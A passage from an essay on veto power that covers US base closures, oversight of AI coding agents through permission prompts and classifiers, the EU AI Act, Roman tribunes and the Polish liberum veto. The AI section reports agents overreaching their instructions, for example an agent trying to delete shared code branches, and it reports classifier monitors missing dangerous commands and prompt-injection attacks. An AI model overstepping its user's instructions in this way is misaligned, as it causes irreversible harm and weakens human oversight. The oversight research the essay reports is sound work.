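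The Pentagon asked for another round in every budget request for fiscal years 2013 to 2018, and Congress declined each time. The disagreement did not simply follow party lines. Senator James Inhofe, a Republican, opposed the Trump administration's request in 2017 while a leading Democrat supported it, as Gould reported in *Inhofe* (2017). Congress also used its control of money to stop the Pentagon from preparing a list, banning the use of funds from the 2019 defense spending law to "propose, plan for, or execute" a new round.

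In 2018 Congress created a narrower procedure without a commission. It lets the secretary of defense close a base if the state's governor recommends it, local governments support it, and the savings will exceed the costs within five years. No state had asked to use it by April 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Pentagon has not asked for a new BRAC round since 2017. The readiness section of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* provides money for base-closure activities but does not authorize a new round.

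The cost of these refusals is hard to estimate. In 2017 the Pentagon estimated that about a fifth of its infrastructure was excess. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found the analysis too inaccurate to give a reasonable estimate. If the figure is even roughly right, Congress is again paying for many bases the military does not need, as it did before 1988.

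Because Congress had created the procedure, it could stop using it. The authority for each round was temporary, and the last authority expired in April 2006. Either chamber could also change its own rules for handling a list. In 1989 the House postponed its vote, and in 2005 it allowed only the majority leader or his designee to call a vote. Gilligan and Krehbiel's argument depends on a legislature keeping its promise not to amend, and they acknowledge that legislatures can break such promises. Being able to break the promise makes it less reliable, but it protects the legislature from an expert whose goals change.

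A bare veto holder lacks this protection because she cannot write new criteria, appoint a different expert or take the decision back. If the expert's bias rises from 1 to 6 in the worked example, she still accepts his proposals and loses 36, because she would lose 50 by refusing. An expert must hold his bias below 5 to keep the trust of a legislature like Congress, but he can let it rise to about 7 if he faces only a veto.

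## Permission prompts for AI coding agents

An AI coding agent is a program that takes a request in ordinary language, such as "make the login page faster," and carries it out by editing files and running commands on the programmer's computer. Some commands can erase work, publish private code or damage a system that customers rely on, so many agents show a permission prompt before they run a command, and the user allows or refuses it. A programmer may face this choice dozens of times in an afternoon, whereas Congress had to judge five lists of base closures in seventeen years.

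The user has more than a veto over the work as a whole, because she wrote the request and can change it. But when the agent proposes a command, she can often only approve or refuse it. If she refuses, that step waits until the agent finds another way or she does it herself. This outcome is seldom terrible, but she started the agent to avoid doing such steps herself.

The best-documented case is Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes the original default settings, which required users to approve every file change and every command. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. The company concluded that many users were approving by reflex, a problem known as approval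 fatigue.

### What an approval rate can show

The approval rate is weak evidence for that conclusion. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 commands and 5 of them are harmful. A perfect reviewer approves the other 995, a rate of 99.5%, which is higher than that of Claude Code's users. Someone who approves everything without reading has a rate of 100%. A user with a 97% rate refuses 30 commands, at least 25 of them harmless, and may have caught all five harmful commands or none of them.

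Five in 1,000 is an assumption, but harmful commands are probably rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models, and classified 0.8% as irreversible. Many irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer, do no harm.

Testing whether people pay attention to permission prompts requires showing them a command known to be harmful. Anthropic did this in a study published in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even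 if the tester approved it.

The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic gave the same commands to a classifier, an AI model that checks each command and allows or blocks it. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

| Reviewer | Share of harmful commands caught | Caught, out of 5 | Harmful commands that run |
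|---|---|---|---|
| Testers after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 0.25 | 4.75 |
| All testers | 13.6% | 0.68 | 4.32 |
| Testers early in a session | 17% | 0.85 | 4.15 |
| Classifier | 89% | 4.45 | 0.55 |

If none of these four reviewers refused a harmless command, each would approve more than 99.5% of commands. But in Anthropic's March tests on 10,000 real actions by its own employees, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4%, which would be about 4 of the 995 harmless commands.

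The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked only 6 that the classifier allowed. It follows that both blocked 137 and that 110 got past both. Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. On this evidence, adding a human veto to the classifier's would stop almost no additional commands.

### How far to trust the comparison

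Anthropic sells Claude Code, and fewer interruptions make it more attractive. Unlike people doing ordinary work, the testers had no project of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful, although knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more so. Some of the decline over a session could have occurred because people who click quickly get through more prompts and so give more of the later answers. But these weaknesses would have to be very large to explain the whole gap between 13.6% and 89%.

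The classifier's miss rate depends on the test. The March version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the classifier missed far more when requests were made deliberately ambiguous. Anthropic wrote in March that switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action.

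Anthropic also has some evidence from real use. Among sessions its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Another AI model also graded the harm.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the independent developer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that constant prompts do not make people safe. But he noted that the classifier still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more confirmation from outside Anthropic, especially on attacks that hide instructions in material the agent reads.

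### When people review well

Independent studies find that people supervise agents better under some conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, errands and travel. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required.

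Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount of money, and participants used this information. Of those who decided on every action, 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let the assistant post publicly that the user was traveling. Unwanted actions were also common, and 18 prompts are probably too few to tire anyone. The catch rate is not directly comparable with Anthropic's, because some participants may have welcomed the airport call, whereas nobody wants a command that wipes a database.

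Prompts for coding agents are often much harder to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of incidents with agents, gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py." Approving this routine-looking command runs whatever code the file contains. The study counts 31 incidents in which the prompt did not tell the user enough and 80 in which the user had allowed everything in advance.

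More time and skill help, at least with finished code. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), 36 programmers used an agent that sometimes produced code with a hidden defect. The code passed the automatic checks, which the participants knew covered only basic functions. They found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they succeeded and 5.8 minutes on those where they failed. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and the six beginners fixed 17%. Frequent use of AI agents made no measurable difference.

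Participants who missed a defect were usually confident in the solution, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases. Alertness after a visible failure also seems to fade fast. When a hidden defect came directly after a task with an obvious error, participants fixed 12 of 24, but when a task with correct code came in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. These numbers are small, but if the pattern holds, a reliable agent's rare errors are harder to catch because users see few failures that remind them to check.

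Participants improved from 28% in the first half of the study to 51% in the second, after they saw how their first solutions had done. Practice may explain part of this, but most permission prompts lack this kind of feedback. Users may not find out for weeks that a command they approved was harmful, and they rarely learn whether a command they refused would have done any harm.

Better displays alone may not be enough. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, designed a new way to show users what an agent had done. Their 12 participants found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy hardly changed, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error. The paper also cites several studies in which agents did better with human help than alone, but people in such systems often have more than a veto, since they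 can also edit the agent's plan or take over the work.

Much of this evidence comes from artificial tasks, a limitation that *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds across research on AI oversight. Surveys of working programmers only partly make up for this. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. About 48% of those who answered the questions on permissions said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed, and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 77% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, so many seem to focus their attention on certain requests rather than stop reviewing altogether.

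### Whole plans and single commands

Claude Code can also ask the user to approve a plan before it starts work. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of single commands. The gap suggests that the same people use a veto differently depending on what they have to judge.

A plan is easier to judge because it comes once per task, so the user has time to read it. It also describes in ordinary language what the agent is trying to do, which she knows more about than the agent does. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, ranks plans and previews of file changes as the most informative things users see. Most prompts instead show one line of raw code, the least informative form. Rejecting a plan also wastes little work, because the agent has not yet acted on it.

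However, the 39% figure has the same weakness as the 97% figure. It does not show how many bad plans users catch. Many of the rejected plans may have been harmless ones that users wanted to adjust, in which case they were using rejection to steer the agent and had some directive power. To learn whether people catch dangerous plans, researchers would have to plant some, as Anthropic did with commands. There is some reason to doubt that people would catch them. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite research in which involving users in planning did not lead them to trust an agent appropriately, and their own participants often accepted wrong answers because the process looked reasonable. A plan is the agent's own account of what it will do, so besides informing users, it may persuade them to approve it.

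Approving a plan also leaves the details open. Anthropic describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches," meaning old copies of a project's code. The agent found copies on a shared server and tried to delete those too, although the user may have meant only the ones on her own machine. She could have approved a plan with that wording and still objected to deleting the shared copies. If she instead vetoed commands one at a time, the agent might try to get the same result with a different command, because she would have rejected a step and not the approach. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems let users either approve plans or veto individual commands.

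These problems suggest two places for a human veto, before the work starts and before the few steps that nobody can undo. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, a system that identified them perfectly would request approval for 8 actions in 1,000. Some professionals already work this way. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's website, describes an engineer who lets the classifier handle most of his work but checks each step himself when he changes live systems. Two others still manually approve messages to other people.

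Experienced users also rely more on stopping an agent while it works. Anthropic found that newer users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But experienced users interrupted it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. They most often interrupted to supply missing information or a correction, which gives the user influence over what the agent does next. But an interruption can come too late if a harmful command takes less than a second.

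### Giving the veto to a machine

After the August study, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, starting August 14, 2026. In auto mode, the classifier reviews commands in place of the user. In October the company announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps on those plans. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a later release made auto mode the default on every plan for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor.

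Many users had already given up their veto. In June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks off. Nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Auto mode brought back a check these users had removed, but it replaced the judgment of anyone who had read every prompt with a machine's, unless they changed the setting.

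The classifier receives the user's messages and the commands the agent wants to run. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve something. The classifier must decide whether the user authorized the command. Most of the misses that Anthropic examined in March happened at this step, when the classifier recognized the danger but mistook something the user had said for consent. The classifier is therefore applying its own interpretation of what the user wants, and if it misreads her and lets a command through, she sees no prompt and does not find out about the mistake.

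She keeps the formal authority to decide, because she can switch modes with a keystroke, but the classifier has real authority over most commands. She also sees some of the hardest cases, because Claude Code goes back to asking her if the classifier blocks three commands in a row or twenty in a session. These prompts are rare and follow an obvious problem, so she should be more alert to them than to a fiftieth routine request. But she may know little about what the agent has been doing for the past hour. One participant in Dissanayake and colleagues' preliminary interviews felt that relying on AI was making their coding skills rusty, and coding skill predicted success in the researchers' experiment.

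Users can also shape the machine's decisions by writing rules in advance, much as Congress set criteria for base closures. This gives them directive power over the review, but Yan's study suggests that many people will not use it fully. One group of participants set a rule of "allow," "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left most decisions to themselves. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Overall, they blocked about 40% of unrequested actions, while people who had set no rules blocked 59.6%. Yan did not test why, but writing the rules may have made people feel protected, so that they looked less closely at each request.

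A machine's veto can also restrict the user. In auto mode, Claude Code ignores her broadest permission rules, and the classifier should never approve sending code or passwords to an outsider, even if she asks. To get around these limits, she has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. The defaults protect her from hasty decisions, but Anthropic wrote them and also makes the agent that the classifier checks. If both models have the same weakness, the classifier may approve the mistakes the agent is most likely to make. A careful human reviewer would be more independent, but the August study found few careful reviewers.

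### The human oversight duty in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, will require human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. An ordinary coding agent would not usually be classed as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.

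Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision in advance. It comes closest for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, where at least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. Two inattentive reviewers can still miss most errors. If each independently caught 13.6% of errors, together they would catch about 25%, and fewer if they tended to miss the same ones.

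The article also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The research on coding agents supports them. One user whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed was aware of not checking the agent's work, and called this a problem of discipline rather than awareness. Telling such a person about automation bias would probably help less than sending fewer and clearer prompts.

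These duties were due to apply to many high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. An amendment that took effect six days before that date postponed them to December 2, 2027, the National Law Review reported. For high-risk AI built into regulated products such as medical devices and machinery, the new date is August 2, 2028, according to the law firm Garrigues.

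## The Roman tribunes

Rome's common citizens, or plebeians, elected tribunes of the plebs each year to protect them from the magistrates. At first the tribunes could do little more than interfere with the magistrates' actions. Over the next four and a half centuries they also became some of Rome's most active lawmakers, and the first emperor then took their powers for himself.

### An office won by walking out

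Roman tradition dates the office of tribune to 494 BC. Livy, in *Ab urbe condita*, a history of Rome he began in the 20s BC, tells how soldiers angry about debt marched out to the Sacred Mount, a hill three miles from the city. They built a camp and stayed for some days without attacking anyone. Soulard (2026), in *How the Tribune of the Plebs Used Veto to Shape Roman Politics*, retells Livy's story of a former centurion whose farm burned while he was away at war. He could not pay the war tax, sold everything he owned and ended up in debt bondage. The patricians, the noble families who dominated the magistracies and the Senate, needed such men to fight. They did not know how long the soldiers in the camp would stay peaceful, or what would happen if a foreign enemy attacked.

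The Senate sent Menenius Agrippa, a good speaker of plebeian origin. He told the soldiers a fable about hands, mouth and teeth that refused to feed an idle belly and wasted away along with it. In the settlement that followed, the plebeians got their own magistrates, called tribunes. Tribunes could protect people against the consuls, Rome's two chief magistrates. Anyone who harmed a tribune committed a grave religious offense, and no patrician could hold the office. The terms Livy lists gave tribunes no say over policy.

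Livy wrote more than 450 years after these events and admits that his sources disagreed. One earlier historian put the walkout on a different hill, and writers differed over how many tribunes the plebeians created at the time. The oldest substantial surviving history of Rome, by the Greek writer Polybius, dates only from the mid-second century BC. The fable is therefore probably legend. Historians still debate whether the tribunes were official magistrates from the start or plebeian leaders whom the state recognized later.

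Koptev notes in *The Making of plebeian secessions in Roman historiography* that in the Roman accounts the plebeians' main weapon was refusing military service, which at least explains why the patricians might have given in. The evidence is much better for the last two centuries BC, because Polybius, Cicero and others described tribunes they could watch.

### How the veto worked

The simplest use of the power was to help one person. If a consul's men seized a citizen, he could call for a tribune, who could come and forbid the arrest. Tribunes could also forbid other acts of magistrates, stop bills before a vote and block decrees of the Senate. This wider power, which historians call intercession, may have grown out of the right to help individuals.

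A tribune had to intervene in person. Aulus Gellius explained in *Noctes Atticae*, a second-century AD miscellany, that the Romans had created tribunes to prevent injustice "before their eyes", not to hear complaints when the parties were absent. For the same reason, a tribune could not leave the city at night. Plutarch wrote in *Quaestiones Romanae* that a tribune's door stayed open day and night, and that he was as accessible to people in need as an altar. He had no power outside Rome and its immediate surroundings, so he could not stop a general in the field.

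Soulard mentions ancient stories of tribunes who snatched bills away or held a man's mouth shut. In the best-known case, in 62 BC, the tribune Metellus Nepos tried to read out a bill to recall the general Pompey and his army to Italy. His fellow tribune Cato grabbed the text. Metellus began to recite it from memory, and another tribune put a hand over his mouth.

Tribunes had no soldiers and lacked the consuls' authority to command. Instead, the plebeians had sworn to protect them, and a sacred law made anyone who attacked a tribune an outcast whom others could harm without punishment. A consul who wanted to push a tribune aside in the crowded Forum had to consider how many people there took the oath seriously. The threat could strongly deter a single official, but an organized crowd or an army had less to fear.

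Tribunes could also block each other. Livy describes a dispute, traditionally dated to 416 BC, in which two tribunes made a proposal that leading senators hated. The senators used persuasion, warnings and promises to win over six of the other tribunes, who agreed to veto the proposal.

In *The Tribunate*, Rousseau notes that the tribunes, who numbered two at first and then five, later asked to double their number. The Senate agreed, expecting to use one tribune to check another. Suppose senators had a one in ten chance of winning over any given tribune. Their chance of winning over at least one would be 19 percent with two tribunes, 41 percent with five and 65 percent with ten. A tribune could block a colleague's bill, but he could not cancel a colleague's veto. Having more tribunes therefore made it easier for a citizen under arrest to find a defender, but harder for a reforming tribune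 to pass a bill, since any of his nine colleagues could block it.

### From blocking laws to making them

Tribunes could call the plebeians together and put resolutions to them. Mommsen, in *The History of Rome*, links this right to the tribunes' later role in legislation. At first, the resolutions did not automatically bind patricians. The Hortensian law of about 287 BC, which followed another plebeian walkout over debt, made them binding on every citizen.

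Tribunes now had directive power as well as a veto, but ordinary citizens gained less. They could vote for or against a tribune's bill but could not amend it or propose their own, so their power in the assembly was a veto over the tribune's proposals. They also had other ways to influence him. Matsusaka (2026), who classifies the Republic as a democracy, emphasizes that the people chose all magistrates in competitive elections and that officeholders served fixed terms.

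The kind of person who became a tribune also changed. After rich plebeian families gained access to the highest offices, their sons often served as tribunes early in their political careers. Tribunes had once stood outside the Senate house, listening for proposals to block. Later they sat in on its meetings, and eventually they could speak and introduce business. A tribune who hoped for higher office had a reason not to use his veto against senators whose support he would soon need.

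The ban on patricians did not guarantee that tribunes would side with the poor, and a patrician could get around it. Publius Clodius Pulcher had a young plebeian adopt him so that he could stand for election. As tribune in 58 BC, he expanded the distribution of grain and drove Cicero into exile.

### The crises of 133 to 23 BC

In 133 BC the tribune Tiberius Gracchus proposed to limit how much public land one person could occupy and give the excess to landless citizens. Another tribune, Marcus Octavius, vetoed the bill. Tiberius threatened to use his own veto to stop all public business until it passed, and then asked the assembly to remove Octavius from office. In the ancient accounts, 17 of the 35 voting groups had voted for removal when Tiberius paused and begged Octavius to give way. Octavius refused, the next group's vote completed the majority needed to remove him, and the land law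 passed.

Tiberius argued that a tribune who worked against the people had forfeited his office. The argument has some force, because Octavius was using a power meant to protect the plebeians to protect large landholders. But if an assembly can dismiss any tribune who blocks a bill it likes, a tribune can block only the bills it would reject anyway. His veto would still work against the consuls and the Senate, but it would no longer restrain a majority of voters or the politician leading them. In 67 BC the tribune Aulus Gabinius began the same kind of vote to remove a colleague who opposed a new command for Pompey. After 17 groups had voted, the colleague withdrew his veto.

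Tiberius then ran for a second term, and his opponents accused him of aiming at tyranny. During a fight over the election, senators and their followers killed him. His brother Gaius, tribune in 123 and 122 BC, used the office mainly to make law. He took control of important juries away from senators, founded colonies and passed new land and grain laws. In his speeches he complained that nobody had answered for his brother's murder. After he failed to win a third term, his opponents killed him too. The oath had deterred attacks on tribunes through the threat of revenge, but in 133 BC powerful men found that they could kill a tribune without suffering any.

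In 88 BC a tribune passed a law that took a military command from the consul Sulla and gave it to his rival Marius. Sulla marched his army into Rome. After he became dictator, he limited the tribunes' powers and barred former tribunes from any further office. Ancient writers disagree about how much of the veto he left. The bar on further office could weaken the tribunate even where the legal power remained, because it gave ambitious politicians a reason to avoid the post. Sulla's restrictions depended on his supporters' control of the state and did not last. A law of 75 BC lifted the bar, and in 70 BC the consuls Pompey and Crassus restored the tribunes' full powers. Both men hoped this would make them popular, so the veto came back partly because voters still valued it.

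The next crisis concerned Julius Caesar's command in Gaul. Losing it would have exposed Caesar to prosecution. As tribune in 50 BC, Gaius Scribonius Curio blocked proposals to take it away. In January 49 BC two of Curio's successors, Mark Antony and Quintus Cassius, vetoed the Senate's moves against Caesar. The Senate responded with an emergency decree, and the two tribunes fled to Caesar's camp. Caesar led his army into Italy, claiming among other things to defend the rights of tribunes.

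Caesar did not respect those rights for long. Later that year the tribune Metellus tried to stop him from taking money from the treasury and, according to ancient accounts, Caesar threatened to kill him. By this time, a tribune's veto held only if the men who commanded armies chose to obey it.

Augustus, Caesar's heir, won the civil wars that followed. In 23 BC he gave up the consulship he had been holding every year, and the Senate and people gave him the powers of a tribune for life. He did not hold the office itself, which was closed to him because he was legally a patrician. He could veto the acts of others and propose laws without facing annual elections or a term limit. He also held supreme command over Rome's armies. Soulard concludes that this combination gave him the first and last say on all matters of state. Rome went on electing tribunes, but none could realistically oppose him.

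### Montesquieu's and Rousseau's objections

Montesquieu objected that tribunes could halt administration as well as legislation. He argued in *Of the Laws Which Establish Political Liberty, with Regard to the Constitution* that executive action has natural limits and usually deals with immediate matters, so stopping it does great harm. He thought a legislature should examine afterwards how officials had carried out its laws.

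This is a good argument for raising an army while an enemy approaches, but the tribune's original task was to stop executive acts, such as a consul's order to seize a debtor. An inquiry held months later does not help someone whom a magistrate has already flogged or imprisoned. Montesquieu's rule would have kept the veto over bills but abolished the protection that the plebeians had walked out to get. A narrower rule could have let tribunes stop acts against individual citizens but not military preparations.

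He also blamed Rome's change of government on the fact that the people could reject decisions but the Senate and magistrates could not. This overlooks the Senate's use of friendly tribunes. The Senate could not veto the assembly's laws itself, but it could often get a tribune to do so, as in the dispute of 416 BC. It could not rely on this, especially after Octavius lost his office.

Rousseau based his warning about tribunates that seize executive power on historical examples. In *The Tribunate*, he cites not only Rome but also Sparta's ephors, who killed a king, and Venice's Council of Ten, which he calls "a tribunal of blood." He writes that Rome's tribunes gradually usurped excessive power, which finally protected the emperors who destroyed the Republic. Augustus fits this warning well, since he governed with a power meant to protect people from their rulers. But the tribunes gained much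 of their power lawfully, including the right to make laws for everyone. The power Augustus inherited would also have been far less dangerous without his armies.

Under Rousseau's plan for regular suspensions, special commissions could bring the tribunate back early in an emergency, and a restored tribune would start with only the power the law allowed. Rousseau acknowledged that no government had tried this. But officials who wanted to do something a tribune would block could wait for the next suspension. Suspensions also might not have helped in Rome, where tribunes already changed every year, because the office grew through laws and precedents that a new tribune could use as easily as an old one.

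### John McCormick's tribunate of citizens chosen by lot

Machiavelli admired the tribunes, unlike many republican writers from Cicero to Montesquieu. *Machiavellian Democracy*, a 2011 book by the American political theorist McCormick, builds on his ideas. Machiavelli held that the rich and prominent want to dominate, while common people mainly want to avoid domination, and that the tribunes made Rome's constitution "nearly perfect." His plan for reforming Florence included similar officials called provosts, an office he closed to the most prominent citizens. According to a review of the book on IUScholarWorks Journals, the provosts could suspend a decision until a large popular council heard an appeal, but they could not veto it outright.

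McCormick proposes an amendment to the United States Constitution that would create a tribunate of 51 citizens, chosen by lot for a single one-year term. People in the wealthiest 10 percent of households would be ineligible. Members would meet every workday and receive a year's salary. He argues, against the philosopher Philip Pettit among others, that elections and courts do not restrain elites enough. In *Can democrats learn from Machiavelli?*, an interview with Jubb and White, he calls such institutions "affirmative action for common citizens."

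In each one-year term, the tribunate could use these powers:

- It could veto one act of Congress, one executive order and one Supreme Court decision. Congress would have to wait a year before proposing the vetoed law again.
- It could call one national referendum on any subject. If voters approved the measure, it would have the force of a federal statute.
- It could begin impeachment proceedings against one federal official in each of the three branches of government.

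A Roman tribune could veto alone and as often as he liked, while McCormick's tribunes would need a majority and have three vetoes a year. They could also call a referendum, which would give them some directive power. At the end of the year, the next group of tribunes could indict them by a two-thirds vote.

The legal scholar Vermeule, in *Power to the People*, points out that elites could pass two bad laws, knowing that the tribunate could veto only one. Even without such tactics, the tribunes have a reason to save their veto. While they still have it, every legislator has some reason to avoid writing the worst law of the year, but once they use it, they cannot stop a worse law passed the next month. Vermeule also worries that ordinary citizens would depend on experts to explain complicated laws, and that elites could influence those experts without bribing any tribunes. McCormick wants the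 experts to be as nonpartisan as possible, but Vermeule replies that experts of both parties can share the same elite bias.

In *Must Realists Be Pessimists About Democracy?*, Arlen and Rossi (2020) propose replacing the single body with five. One would watch officeholders and could begin one impeachment a year. The others would deal with direct lobbying, indirect influence through groups such as Super PACs (which raise unlimited money for campaigns), media ownership and philanthropy. Each of these four could use one veto and call one referendum a year within its subject. Members would serve two years, giving them more time to learn. This answers part of the complaint about knowledge, but legislators could still use Vermeule's tactic of passing two bad laws, because an assembly could veto only one a year.

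A review also called *Machiavellian Democracy* (2011), on the website Equality by Lot, argues that 51 people are too few to represent the public accurately and are easy for lobbyists to target. A simple calculation supports the first objection. If 45 percent of eligible citizens want to veto a law, a random group of 51 has a nearly 25 percent chance of containing a majority for the veto, compared with about 1 percent for a group of 501. The reviewer also doubts that the American constitution, which is already prone to gridlock, needs another veto.

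He prefers to let elected politicians write laws and a large assembly chosen by lot accept or reject them. He takes the idea from James Harrington, the seventeenth-century English theorist, who compared it to two girls sharing a cake. One cuts and the other chooses, so the first has a reason to cut fairly. The girl who chooses can take either piece, but an assembly that rejects a law gets the reversion. If the reversion is bad, a proposer can exploit it, as Oregon's voters found. The comparison holds only if the reversion is about as good for the assembly as a fair law would be.

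Other critics object to excluding the rich. Prinz and Westphal (2024), in *The Tribunate as a Realist Democratic Innovation*, think that defining elites by wealth misses newer conflicts, and they would draw members from the whole population. Their tribunate would also help set the political agenda. *Why don't philosophers propose institutional reforms?* argues that the exclusion conflicts with liberal principles. It proposes tribunes whose only power would be to call a popular vote on repealing a law, and who would all lose office after three failed votes. Harting (2023), in *An Egalitarian Case for Class-Specific Political Institutions*, defends bodies that exclude the wealthy.

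*Democratic Innovation Beyond Contestation* (Austrup, 2024) argues that proposals modeled on the tribunate focus too much on contesting decisions and neglect who makes the law. Affluent people are heavily overrepresented in legislatures, so some laws that would help poorer citizens may never come to a vote, and a veto cannot produce them. McCormick's referendum could produce one such law a year. Austrup would go further and reserve places on party lists for working-class candidates.

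Smith and Owen (2011) suggested in *Machiavellian democratic innovations* that trade unions and labor parties could do the tribunate's job. McCormick agreed that organized labor and a free press had done so in the past, but told Jubb and White that both had lost much of their force. He also thinks that modern citizens lack the strong distrust of the rich that Romans and Florentines had, which makes it harder to win support for an institution like the one he proposes. Vermeule adds that if McCormick is right about the power of elites, they will probably block the amendment.

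## The Polish liberum veto

The liberum veto (Latin for "free veto") let any deputy in the parliament of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth, the state that Poland and Lithuania formed in 1569, end the whole session by calling out "I do not allow it." This also voided every law the session had already passed. The power was much stronger than that of Rome's ten tribunes, each of whom could block a bill. It developed in the seventeenth century and lasted until 1791.

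The parliament, the Sejm, represented only the nobility, who also elected the king. Local assemblies of nobles sent deputies to it, usually with written instructions, and an ordinary session lasted about six weeks. By the later seventeenth century the Sejm treated the laws of each session as a single whole, so a deputy could not block one tax without blocking the session's other laws.

### From general agreement to a single objection

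Zielińska explains in *Jak liberum veto „wygórowało” w Rzeczypospolitej* that in the first half of the sixteenth century, deputies to the Sejm argued until the doubters agreed or fell silent, instead of deciding by majority. Sometimes they went home to consult their voters. If a few provinces still objected, a law could pass, but it bound only the provinces that had agreed to it. Deputies could also put off a dispute until the next session, and they took little notice of colleagues who threatened to walk out.

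Nobles distrusted majority voting because they feared the king would buy a majority with the offices and crown lands he handed out. When Sigismund III openly asked for an end to unanimity, many joined an armed rebellion in 1606.

In 1652 Władysław Siciński, a deputy from Upytė in Lithuania, objected to extending the session beyond its legal limit and then left. The speaker, Andrzej Maksymilian Fredro, accepted his objection, and the session ended without passing any laws. Lewandowska-Malec (2025), in *Uwagi na marginesie książki Michała Zbigniewa Dankowskiego Liberum veto*, argues that Fredro's mistake was to let the objection stand after Siciński had gone. Once a deputy leaves, the others can no longer bargain with him or persuade him to change his mind.

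Later practice made objecting even more powerful. From 1666 the speaker had to suspend business whenever a deputy objected, and it stayed suspended until the deputy relented, while the session's six weeks kept running. In 1669 a veto ended a session before its time was up, and in 1688 one ended a session before the deputies had chosen a speaker.

Deputies tried to limit the right to veto. They distinguished objections based on law from those that served a private interest, and refused to recognize protests that arrived after a session had closed. Lewandowska-Malec thinks these attempts failed because nobles saw the veto as part of their freedom of speech.

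The table shows how often sessions failed. The figures up to 1696 are Zielińska's, and those for Augustus III follow Perłakowski (2021), in *Between Liberty and Crisis*.

| King | Sessions | Broken up or without result | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigismund III (1587–1632) | 37 | 6 | 16% |
| Władysław IV (1632–1648) | 15 | 3 | 20% |
| John Casimir (1648–1668) | 20 | 7 | 35% |
| Michael (1669–1673) | 6 | 4 | 67% |
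| John III (1674–1696) | 12 | 6 | 50% |
| Augustus II (1697–1733) | 18 | 10 | 56% |
| Augustus III (1733–1763) | 14 | 13 | 93% |

Before 1652, breaking up a session took a sizable group of deputies. Even later, some sessions failed without a formal veto because opponents talked until time ran out. In 1746 they dragged out the debates and refused to let anyone bring in the candles the Sejm needed to continue after dark.

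### Buying a veto

The magnates, the richest noble families, were the first to exploit the rule systematically. War had impoverished many lesser nobles, who came to depend on magnates for protection and income. A magnate who feared that the Sejm would strengthen the king or a rival family could have a local assembly instruct its deputies to insist on some demand, even if this destroyed the session. One of his dependents would then object.

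Even reformers used the veto when their property was at stake. The Czartoryski family wanted a larger army and a working Sejm, but in 1754 it broke up a session that threatened to annul its share of a great estate. In 1762 the family's ally Stanisław Poniatowski, who became king two years later, broke up another session.

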